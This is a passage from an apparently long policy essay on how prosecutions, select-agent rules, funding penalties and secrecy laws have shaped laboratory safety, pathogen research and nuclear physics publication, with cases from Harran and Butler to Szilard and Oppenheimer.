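Harran's still seems to be the only felony case in the United States against a professor over a laboratory death, but European and Chinese authorities have also pursued academics. In November 2010, before Los Angeles prosecutors charged Harran, a French criminal court sentenced a laboratory scientist over a 2006 explosion in a laboratory building in Mulhouse, caused by a leaking ethylene cylinder. According to ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, the scientist, who had himself been injured, received an 18-month suspended sentence and a fine of €8,000 for involuntary manslaughter and injury.

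On 26 December 2018, an explosion at Beijing Jiaotong University in China killed three graduate students who were working on a wastewater project. Magnesium powder and phosphoric acid in a mixer had produced hydrogen, which a spark ignited. According to an account by Nanyang Institute of Technology, investigators found that the professor in charge had illegally bought and stored large amounts of dangerous chemicals and had not told the students about the risks. Police opened criminal cases against the professor and the laboratory's manager. Han (2019) reported in *Twelve University Officials Punished for Deadly Lab Explosion* that the university also disciplined 12 officials, including its Communist Party chief and its president.

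School staff have been prosecuted too. France 3's *Procès de l'éthanol* (2020) reported that a court in Normandy gave a science teacher and the former head of her school six-month suspended sentences after an ethanol experiment burned an 11-year-old pupil. The teacher also burned her hand in the accident.

These cases show that laboratory accidents can lead to criminal liability outside California, and that penalties can extend beyond the person who ran the experiment. They provide little evidence about deterrence, because nobody has compared French or Chinese laboratories before and after the cases, as Galasso and colleagues did for California.

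### Missing accident data

There is no good evidence on whether this extra care prevented injuries. Gibson and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the effect on UCLA's accident rate had "yet to be established". Scientific American's *Danger in School Labs* explained that no one tracked laboratory accidents nationally as a separate category. The best-known figure, 120 accidents at universities between 2001 and 2011, comes from the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. It can't be used as a rate because it covers only the incidents the board could document. Ménard and Trant concluded in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* that researchers had not gathered the data needed to see whether attitudes and behaviour had changed.

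Fear of prosecution could distort even a good count of accidents, because it gives professors a reason to keep quiet about minor ones as well as a reason to prevent them. Reporting was already poor before Harran's case. A UCLA student caught fire in a chemistry laboratory in November 2007 and spent a week in hospital, but the state safety agency didn't learn about it until nearly two years later. A fall in reported injuries after a prosecution could therefore mean that fewer people were hurt or that fewer injuries were reported, and a rise could mean that people had started reporting properly.

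In 2012 UCLA's new Center for Laboratory Safety and the publisher of *Nature* surveyed about 2,400 scientists, mostly in the United States and Britain. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* reported that 86% thought their laboratory was a safe place to work, yet almost half had been injured there, from animal bites to inhaled chemicals. About 30% had seen an injury serious enough to need medical attention. More than a quarter of junior researchers had not reported an injury of their own to their supervisor.

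Junior and senior scientists described safety in their laboratories differently. Around 40% of juniors said that people worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with 26% of seniors. Only 12% of juniors agreed that safety took precedence over everything else, compared with 36% of seniors. This matters because the professor faces the legal liability, but students usually do the experiments. A professor who fears prosecution still has to persuade students to work safely, including those working alone on a holiday.

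The survey went by email to people registered on the journal's website and to research leaders, who passed it on, so the percentages do not represent all scientists. It also ran only once, while Harran's case was pending, so it can't show whether the prosecution changed anything. In *A Culture of Safety* (2019), a letter to laboratory heads ten years after the fire, the safety office at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill asked whether academic laboratories had become safer and wrote that the answer was "not a resounding 'yes'".

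### Paperwork or shock

Safety specialists disagree about how much good the prosecution did. Russ Phifer, then head of a national registry of chemists, said in Chemistry World's 2014 article *Out-of-court agreement resolves ongoing lab safety case* that the case had done more for laboratory safety than anything else in 20 years. Harry Elston, the editor of a journal on chemical safety, said the district attorney had got the attention of every research institution in the country. On this view, Harran did not need to go to prison for the case to have an effect, because professors learned from the charge alone that they could be prosecuted too. This fits the prediction that an investigation can change behaviour without a conviction.

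Paul Bracher, a chemist at Saint Louis University, thought the outcome mattered a great deal. He called the $10,000 payment less than a slap on the wrist for someone who, by his account, earned $300,000 a year. He expected the deal to weaken safety slightly by showing that the government was not serious. The two opinions are compatible if the charge frightened people and the settlement then reassured them. The return of flammable chemicals after 2015 is consistent with that explanation, but also with Galasso's, which is that laboratories had learned to use them safely.

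Other critics object that legal pressure leads more reliably to record-keeping than to safety. Ryan Marcheschi, a UCLA postdoctoral researcher who worked with explosive compounds, said that much of the tightening at the university was extra paperwork, although he wondered whether the charges might be what was needed. In the 2012 survey, two-fifths of scientists said that their training focused on complying with regulations rather than improving safety, while 32% disagreed. One wrote that the aim of the training was "blind compliance to avoid liability". However, two-thirds thought that inspections improved safety.

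The most serious complaint is about what universities told their staff. *In the wake of the Harran plea deal*, published in Scientific American, described science faculty, none of them chemists, whose administrators had told them that the university would not back them legally after any accident, however well they had prepared. Most of them did not know the details of the case or the names of the people involved. The article argued that this position probably would not survive in court, and that professors cannot provide safety officers, training programmes and properly equipped rooms as an institution can. Professors who believe that precautions will not affect the penalty have less reason to take them and more reason to give up the experiment.

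Reed (2019), general counsel of the University of Oregon, also had doubts. In the talk *People v. Harran*, Reed put the cost of the case in the millions of dollars, called enforcement by safety offices an "inadequate tool", and argued that pressure has to come from academic leaders. UCLA's new system used both enforcement and pressure from academic leaders, since a laboratory that ignored an inspector would then be contacted by its own department chair.

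## Costlier work and fewer partners: pathogen research under criminal penalties

Patrick Harran faced a general law on deaths at work. For research on dangerous pathogens, the US Congress wrote prison terms that apply to individual scientists. Within eight months it also required laboratories to register, vet their staff and tighten security. Federal spending on the same research rose at about that time. Because fear, compliance costs and funding all increased together, the effect of fear is harder to isolate than in chemistry.

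### From shipping rules to prison terms

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, used a fake letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. Police later found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law at the time stopped anyone from acquiring plague, and Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*).

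Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which told the health department to list the pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health, now known as select agents. The first list had 42 entries, and from April 1997 anyone who shipped or received one had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Laboratories that stored an agent without shipping or receiving it did not have to register. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the bacterium, but because of this gap in registration, the CDC's list was probably incomplete.

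The USA PATRIOT Act, signed on 26 October 2001, made it a crime to knowingly possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by research or another peaceful purpose. The maximum prison sentence is ten years. The offence does not cover agents in their natural setting, so a rancher with a plague-infected rodent on the property commits no crime.

The Act also barred "restricted persons" from having select agents for any purpose. They include people convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison, users of illegal drugs, anyone whom a court has ever committed to a mental institution, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and nationals of countries that the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. A microbiologist charged with an unrelated fraud would therefore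 lose access to their own cultures on the day of the indictment.

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 extended registration to everyone who possessed or used a select agent. Laboratories must submit the name and fingerprints of each person who needs access, and the Justice Department checks whether that person falls into a restricted category. The law also provides for inspections and security standards. By the end of 2012 the programme covered more than 400 facilities and about 13,000 people. That year the government added stricter requirements for the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, Ebola and plague. Laboratories that hold these agents need a third physical barrier and must keep assessing whether their staff are suitable.

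It is unclear how much the rules improved security. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or releases and no reports of theft. Investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments. No comparable count exists from before the rules, and someone with microbiological training could still isolate many select agents from nature. Morse, who co-chaired the committee behind the 1996 framework, accepts that the benefit is hard to establish.

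### Two prosecutions

The first researcher charged under the PATRIOT Act was Tom Foral, a graduate student. In November 2001 FBI agents found two vials marked "anthrax" in Foral's freezer at the University of Connecticut. According to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, the vials held tissue from a cow that had died of the disease years earlier. Foral had kept them after a professor asked for help clearing out a broken freezer. In July 2002 prosecutors charged Foral with unjustified possession. Foral's supervisors said that graduate students learn to keep specimens, while the prosecutors pointed out that Foral had no plans to do research on anthrax. Foral accepted visits to a probation officer, community service and a letter in the file of a military training programme, saying that "lawyers are too expensive".

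No court therefore decided whether a reference collection counts as a peaceful purpose that justifies possession. Calfee and Craswell analysed this kind of vague standard, and people who dislike risk can easily avoid it by destroying anything they are not using.

Thomas Butler's case was much better known and legally more complicated. Butler was head of infectious diseases at Texas Tech University's medical centre and had worked on plague in Tanzania. According to the Fifth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Butler* (2005), the university wrote to him on 9 January 2003 about an investigation into his contracts with drug companies. Four days later he reported 30 vials of plague bacteria missing from his laboratory, and FBI agents reached Lubbock within hours. Butler then told them he had accidentally destroyed the vials.

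A grand jury indicted Butler in April 2003 on 15 counts. Brickley reported at the time, in *Of Cuffs and Custodians*, that none of them alleged a breach of the new select agent rules. In August prosecutors added 54 more counts, mostly about money. Companies had paid the university $2,400 for each patient in a drug study and had paid Butler the same amount under separate contracts that the university apparently did not know about.

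| Charges against Butler | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Theft, fraud and embezzlement over contracts | Guilty on 44 counts, not guilty on 10 |
| Shipping plague bacteria to Tanzania: illegal export, illegal transport and a false waybill | Guilty on 3 counts |
| Other illegal transport of plague bacteria | Not guilty on 9 counts |
| Lying to FBI agents | Not guilty on 2 counts |
| Tax | Not guilty on 1 count |

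The judge sentenced Butler to two years in prison, fined him $15,000 and ordered him to repay the university $38,675. The judge could have imposed nine years, according to *Butler Gambles on Appeal* (Malakoff, 2004). In March 2004 the same judge said that Butler's research had saved millions of lives, according to *The Case of Thomas Butler* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). At sentencing, Butler told the U.S. District Court that the bacteria belonged to the Tanzanian government and that the shipment had harmed no one. He also gave up his medical licence.

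We can learn little about select agent law from Butler's case, because the jury convicted him mostly over contracts and three times over one shipment. But a single mistaken report had brought the FBI to the laboratory, and the investigation then extended to his taxes, contracts and customs forms. A plague researcher reading about the case in 2003 would probably have worried about more than select agent law, since few researchers can be sure that every form they have signed would pass such an investigation.

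### Protests, destroyed cultures and worry

As Butler's trial began, four Nobel laureates condemned the prosecution (Miller, *Nobel Laureates declare support for Butler*). The president of the National Academy of Sciences had already written to the Attorney General, and the New York Academy of Sciences did the same (Miller, *More support for Butler*). In 2005 a group of physicians and scientists objected in *Destroying the Life and Career of a Valued Physician-Scientist* (Murray, Anderson and colleagues). Several of these protests included warnings that the case would drive scientists away from biodefence. They are good evidence of anger, but they do not establish that anyone left the field.

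There is better evidence that people destroyed cultures. Popular Science reported that John Collier, a leading anthrax researcher at Harvard, had destroyed his only strain, and that some universities had advised their scientists to destroy any agents they were not using. These losses matter because microbes evolve quickly, no two collections are identical, and investigators need varied samples to trace an attack to its source. The White House science office was worried enough to ask microbiologists to send unwanted stocks to a federal facility in Maryland instead, although the senders could not get them back.

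The most notorious loss was Iowa State University's entire anthrax collection, which the university destroyed in October 2001. President Bush had not yet signed the PATRIOT Act, so the new offence cannot have been the cause. The university may have wanted to avoid guarding the collection during an anthrax scare. Morse raises a similar doubt about other collections, since curators may have destroyed them because the new rules made them more expensive to keep, and some had probably been short of money for years.

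A few prominent scientists announced that they would stop working with select agents rather than meet the legal requirements. Ronald Atlas, then president of the American Society for Microbiology, told Popular Science that researchers were used to having "30 days to correct a situation, not years in jail". Barbara Johnson, who led the American Biological Safety Association, disagreed, pointing out that breaches of workplace safety law could already lead to prison. She predicted that laboratories would rush into the field once biodefence funding arrived.

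The closest thing to a measurement of fear is an email survey from 2007 and 2008, reported in Sutton (2009), *Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety*. Of 509 researchers who led or co-led funded biodefence projects, 198 replied. Many respondents worked with some of the deadliest organisms. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how concerned they were about accidentally breaking the select agent rules and harming their careers, 64% chose 3 or more. Asked about injury or death at work, 84% chose 3 or less.

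The contrast is a little weaker than it looks because people who chose the midpoint count towards both percentages. The question also asked about damage to a career, which could come from a failed inspection as easily as from a trial. The sample included only researchers who still had biodefence funding, so it missed anyone who had already quit the field out of fear. Sutton ran a law centre at Texas Tech, Butler's former university, where the case may have made the subject seem more urgent.

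Still, the answers suggest that part of the problem was vague rules that researchers worried about breaking by accident. About three-quarters of respondents wanted more specific requirements for training in how to comply, and 59% said they would call an anonymous legal hotline. Few objected to regulation itself, as 93.4% said the government should regulate select agents.

### The price of a paper

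Morse describes the main attempt to measure the laws' effect on research, a 2010 study by Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover.

The field grew on most measures. Researchers published more papers a year after 2002, new scientists entered, and US institutions collaborated more, the Army's laboratories much more. Johnson's prediction held up better than the warnings of an exodus. But authors also entered and left the field faster than before, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Morse suggests that some of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

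The striking change was in cost. The table converts the study's averages into dollars per paper.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper before | After | Rise in cost | Rise relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times | 1 |

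The last column applies difference-in-differences to ratios. Unregulated papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive, so that much of the rise probably had nothing to do with the select agent rules. Dividing by 1.5 reduces the rise from 5.7 to about 3.7 times for anthrax and from 2.3 to about 1.5 times for Ebola. Rounding alone makes the anthrax figure uncertain, because a true average of anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 papers after 2002 would put the adjusted rise between 3.2 and 4.4 times.

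Even the adjusted figures overstate the cost of the rules. If compliance alone had made anthrax papers 3.7 times as expensive, it would have taken about 73 cents of every research dollar. Morse gives several other reasons for the increase. The study did not account for the kind of research funded, and animal experiments in high-security laboratories cost far more than test-tube work. Laboratory animals had also become more expensive. Universities were making scientists charge more of their salaries to grants, but that should have affected *Klebsiella* research too, so the comparison already removes part of that effect.

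The surge in funding could itself have lowered the number of papers per dollar. If a field's funding quadruples in one year and the new grants take three years to produce papers, output per dollar falls by three-quarters at first, even if researchers have no extra paperwork. *Klebsiella* is a poor control for this effect because it was not a target of the biodefence programme.

Some of the rise came from the rules. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research money for security upgrades. Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that researchers told Casman money had gone on cameras, guards and walls, and some said their work took twice as long. They had to record exact volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory. The researchers Grant quotes complain about paperwork and delay, but none mentions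 fear of prosecution.

The evidence on foreign partners is more suggestive of a chilling effect. After 2002, joint papers by US and foreign authors increased for Ebola but declined for anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. The select agent rules did not restrict most of that work. Canes-Wrone and Dorf found a similar decline in abortion care, among lawful activity close to what was banned. But foreign laboratories also had their own reasons to pull back. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that other countries had passed similar laws and become reluctant to share samples. She had been waiting nine months for a sample from Germany of a virus that had killed an American soldier.

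### Laboratories that gave up

Institutions have probably abandoned more select agent work than individual scientists have. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) spoke to researchers, safety staff, public health laboratories and companies about the rules. Many laboratories let their registration lapse after the government tightened the rules in 2005, and others left after 2012. The cost of security was a major reason. Maintaining alarms and barriers cost about as much as buying them, and checks on one person with access to the most dangerous agents could cost more than $2,000.

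Laboratories that stayed in the programme limited whom they hired and hosted. Hensley said that getting clearance for her Army laboratory took about a month in 1998 and six to nine months by 2010. Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012) reported in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* that federal background investigations took 3 to 24 months, with training still to follow. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they could not afford to pay them while they waited. Others ended or cut back their programmes for visiting scientists. Most host institutions required visitors to go through local vetting even if their home university had already cleared them, partly because the hosts worried about their own liability.

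Berger and colleagues did not count how often any of this happened, and because they set out to record costs, they probably heard more about expenses than about fear. University officials told them that researchers resented the psychological assessments and other intrusive checks. The officials had not seen anyone leave the programme to avoid these checks, but they thought resentment of the programme as a whole had contributed to some departures.

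French rules carry maximum prison terms of five to seven years and fines of up to €750,000. Goossens (2024), in *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*, describes laboratories destroying collections to avoid an endless cycle of tracking and surveillance. At first the rules covered any piece of anthrax DNA longer than 500 base pairs, even if harmless microbes had the same sequence. Goossens, who worked on anthrax at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, writes that French scientists felt like suspects. The institute ended its anthrax research in 2015. Goossens doesn't say why, and short-term funding and laboratory closures were also changing the field. Germany passed no new biosecurity law after 2001, according to Morse, and relied on its older safety rules. Comparing French and German publications on the same organisms could help isolate the effect of the French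 penalties, but neither Goossens nor Morse does this.

### Withdrawing money instead of threatening prison

Governments can also stop pathogen research by refusing to pay for it. In October 2014 the US government paused federal funding for gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced a review of proposed experiments. A virologist who continued with private money during the pause would have committed no crime. But the pause affected every federal grant holder doing this work at once, whereas prosecutions under the select agent laws have been rare. The experiments could have stopped for lack of money even if no researcher feared prosecution.

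Debarment bars particular organisations or people from receiving government grants or contracts for a set period. In January 2025 the US health department imposed five-year debarments on EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that had passed grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and its former president, Peter Daszak. The department accused EcoHealth of failing to monitor the Wuhan laboratory's experiments properly and to report on time. Officials did not need a jury or proof beyond reasonable doubt. Butler's prison term was two years, so debarment can keep a scientist who depends on federal grants out of research for longer than a criminal sentence would.

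An executive order that President Trump signed on 5 May 2025 made this kind of penalty a general threat. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused it in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. Researchers or institutions that break the terms can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The order also allows officials to attribute a researcher's breach to the institution, so a university with hundreds of grants has far more to lose from a borderline experiment than the virologist who proposes it, and a strong reason to refuse permission.

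Criminal cases continued alongside the funding penalties. In June 2025 prosecutors in Michigan charged Yunqing Jian, a Chinese researcher at the University of Michigan, over smuggling a fungus that attacks wheat but is not a select agent. Jian pleaded guilty that November to smuggling and making false statements, and the judge sentenced Jian to the five months already served. As in Butler's case, the successful charges concerned the movement of samples and what the researcher had told officials.

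In the Netherlands, the threat of criminal penalties affected the publication of research. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. In 2012 the Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence before sending the paper to the American journal *Science*, because export control can treat technical information as goods. Fouchier first said he would submit it without one, but then applied under protest. The government approved the application in April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

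Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that scientists do not need permission to publish basic research. A court in Haarlem ruled against it in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside without deciding the question, because Fouchier already had his licence. The dispute delayed one paper by a few months at most, but it left Dutch virologists unsure whether they could go to prison for submitting later papers.

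## Holding back results: nuclear physics with and without legal penalties

Ron Fouchier delayed a bird flu paper because the Dutch government insisted on a licence, but in 1940 American physicists withheld discoveries about atomic fission although no law required it. In 1946 Congress made disclosing such information a crime that could carry the death penalty. Nuclear physics therefore makes it possible to compare how researchers held back results before and after legal penalties, although a world war and the Cold War also changed much else.

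### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a nucleus hit by one neutron released two, each could set off a reaction in another nucleus, and the energy would multiply. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard also proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, found scientific secrecy alien and suspected he wanted to make money from the patent.

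In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each split released. Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, who was studying the question at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might receive a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's group published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

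The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed for secrecy. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority view and asked the journal to wait.

Szilard's friends cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but editors would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers, and Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted the plan would work.

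Joliot refused in early April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his group found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees. If others published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power. They expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, Smyth attributed the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, but Joliot's cable mentions the news service.

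Nobody on either side faced a legal penalty for publishing or for keeping quiet, but physicists who waited risked losing credit and funding. The Columbia group stopped withholding its results and published, and on 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

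### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans largely continued. At the April 1940 meeting of the US government's uranium committee, Szilard got only a suggestion from an admiral that the scientists censor themselves. By then he had withheld a paper of his own and begun persuading others, one at a time, to do the same.

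| Finding | Who held it back | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | Fermi, Szilard and colleagues | March 1939, until Joliot refused |
| Calculations suggesting that a reactor would work | Szilard | February 1940 |
| How uranium absorbs neutrons | Herbert Anderson, a graduate student whose thesis was already in proof | April 1940 |
| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons | Anderson and Fermi, at the request of George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist | Spring 1940 |
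| A reactor could make a new element, later called plutonium, that would also split | Louis Turner of Princeton | May 1940 |

The carbon result may have mattered most. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them, and carbon is cheap and plentiful. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too much, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Because of the secrecy, French and British physicists also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

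Persuading scientists individually to withhold results did not stop every publication. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by two Berkeley scientists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, on the first step towards plutonium. They had not seen the work's connection with fission, and physicists as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already persuaded the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to appoint a committee on publications, and he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. Breit passed each paper to a small group of physicists and told the editor whether to publish. According to Weart, censorship of American fission research was total within a few weeks. Smyth stressed that the arrangement was "purely voluntary".

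The war better explains why Breit's plan held than its protection of authors' claims to be first or its reliance on journal editors, since Szilard's plan had both features. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The German army was then pursuing the remains of the French army. Lawrence's statement is good evidence of motive because he gave his reason at the time rather than in a memoir.

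The war had also made delaying publication much less of a disadvantage, since the main European rivals had already stopped publishing. Breit had the backing of a national body, whereas Joliot had dismissed Szilard's plan partly because no leading American scientist had written in support of it. We can't tell from Weart's letters and interviews how much each factor mattered.

The number of papers published can't show it either. Smyth notes that war work absorbed most American physicists and soon reduced the number of papers reaching the committee almost to nothing. *Time* reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was not secret. Most of the decline in publication probably came from physicists moving to war work, since the committee had few papers left to stop.

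### Secret from the moment of creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced voluntary restraint and wartime rules with permanent law. It created a category called Restricted Data, which, as the historian Wellerstein (2012) explains in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons". It also covered data on producing fissionable material and using it for power. Restricted Data is called "born secret" because it is secret from the start unless the government releases it, whereas an ordinary military document is secret only if an official decides to classify it. The Act was unclear about whether this applied to a private citizen who worked something out alone, though many people at the time thought it did.

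The secrecy clause entered the bill in a Senate committee in April 1946. According to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, the House added FBI investigations of everyone with access, and death or life imprisonment for misuse or espionage. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 but kept the Restricted Data category, and it removed the death penalty in 1969. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign nation can still go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that it will be used that way faces up to ten years. This is the kind of vague standard Calfee and Craswell studied, because an author has to guess what a court would think readers might do with the data.

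Prosecutors have seldom used these powers against people who published. Elsea (2010) found in *Criminal Prohibitions on the Publication of Classified Defense Information* that prosecutors had used the secrecy statutes almost exclusively against insiders who gave secrets to foreign agents and against the agents themselves. Counsel Stack's *Communication of Restricted Data* lists reported decisions from 1965, 1979, 2015 and 2023 under the main offence, though the list is not a count of prosecutions. The 1979 decision concerned a magazine, and the others concerned people accused of passing or offering secrets to a foreign power. The plasma physicist J. Reece Roth went to prison decades after the 1979 decision, but under export control law.

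Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that prosecutors sometimes drop charges because an open trial would reveal the secret. In 1951 the government declassified the idea of implosion, squeezing a bomb's core until it explodes, to use it as evidence against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. A physicist who published in good faith therefore faced a severe penalty but was unlikely to receive it. Nagin's research suggests that such a threat should deter only weakly, so another pressure probably discouraged publication.

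### Physicists who censored themselves

Wellerstein describes nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who set out to prove that there was no secret to keep. They had worked on radar during the war and never had access to bomb research. In autumn 1945 they gave seminars on the bomb, using published papers and Smyth's account, and turned their notes into a book. One chapter described implosion, which the government still considered so secret that the word was taboo.

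Their publisher, McGraw-Hill, showed the manuscript to two critics, who thought the War Department would object to parts of it. The scientists held a press conference against censorship but then agreed to send the department a copy. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, the main bomb laboratory, advised the department not to comment, since asking for cuts would show where the secrets were. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, overruled him and insisted that the section be removed, or the department would write to the publisher objecting to the book.

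The scientists agreed to the cut in July 1946, days before the Atomic Energy Act became law. In return, they asked Groves for a letter saying they were not under suspicion, but he declined. In 1947 an FBI agent suggested that William Stephens, who led the group, write down from memory who held the 30 or 40 copies of the draft. Stephens first asked what would happen to those people. Another publisher was willing to print the book but wanted official approval. The book appeared in late 1948, without the section on bomb design, and attracted almost no attention. That year Robert Vought, who had worked on it as a graduate student, had to defend his part in it at a security clearance hearing.

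The prospect of the new law may have worried them, but the explicit threat in 1946 came in a letter to a publisher. Their request to Groves suggests that they feared suspicion as much as prosecution, and Vought's hearing showed that this fear was justified. Stephens came to believe that they could have avoided the whole problem by not asking officials for their opinion, and a rule that discourages people from asking is a poor way to keep dangerous details out of print.

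Publishers faced similar pressure. In March 1950 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that controlled nuclear information, oversaw the burning of thousands of copies of *Scientific American* because of an article on the hydrogen bomb. According to *Born secret* (2021), a review in *Nature* of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, every statement that worried the government was already public.

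Wellerstein found no significant challenge of this kind from outsiders in the 1950s and 1960s, and concludes that "few dared to push the envelope". His judgement is based on archives, which would not record a physicist who dropped an idea without telling anyone. Many of the people best able to test the limits were also working inside the system by then.

*Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes the classified community that the national laboratories built, with its own conferences, publications and committees. Research that disappeared from open journals could therefore continue in secret ones, although fewer people could check it or build on it. The book calls the scientists' acceptance of secrecy a "pragmatic and patriotic" adjustment. Quist suggests that wartime work had made peacetime controls seem less strange to them.

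The arrangement still had serious drawbacks for individual scientists. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, told an interviewer that classified projects had cut them off from mainstream research. Some academics refused to send them drafts of papers. Other able scientists declined to advise the commission because they thought full clearance absurd for subjects such as general genetics. Their reaction was closer to irritation at the burden of compliance than to fear. Szilard moved to biology after the war, but the new Argonne laboratory had already denied him a post. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* attributes that refusal largely to Groves's influence. Nobody seems to have counted how many physicists changed fields to avoid secrecy.

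### The Oppenheimer hearing

*Edward Condon and the cold war politics of loyalty*, in Physics Today, explains that scientists on classified projects could not continue their work without security clearance. The government could withhold clearance without proving a crime.

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the war and then became the government's leading adviser on nuclear weapons. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance over 24 allegations about his past associations with Communists and his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. He asked for a hearing. *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (Physics Today, 2026) reports that a three-member board recommended against him with one dissent on 27 May 1954, and that the commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June. The clearance would have expired the next day. Henry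 Smyth, who had written the 1945 account, cast the dissenting vote on the commission. He wrote in his opinion, which the commission published, that nothing in the record suggested Oppenheimer had ever divulged a secret.

This was a professional sanction, with no fine or prison sentence. Oppenheimer kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, as the American Physical Society's *June 29, 1954* notes. But the hearing humiliated him and ended his influence on government.

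The best evidence of how colleagues reacted comes from Los Alamos. *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* (Jaeggli, 2022) describes how Fred Ribe, a physicist three years out of his doctorate, wrote a protest after the board's vote and sent it to nearly 3,000 mail stops at the laboratory. He collected 282 signatures within a day and eventually 494, including his own. More than 80% of the Theoretical Division signed. The signatories warned that the decision would make it harder to recruit scientists for defence work. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, replied that the commission did not want "yes men". He then visited the laboratory, where scientists told him that the hearing had badly damaged morale.

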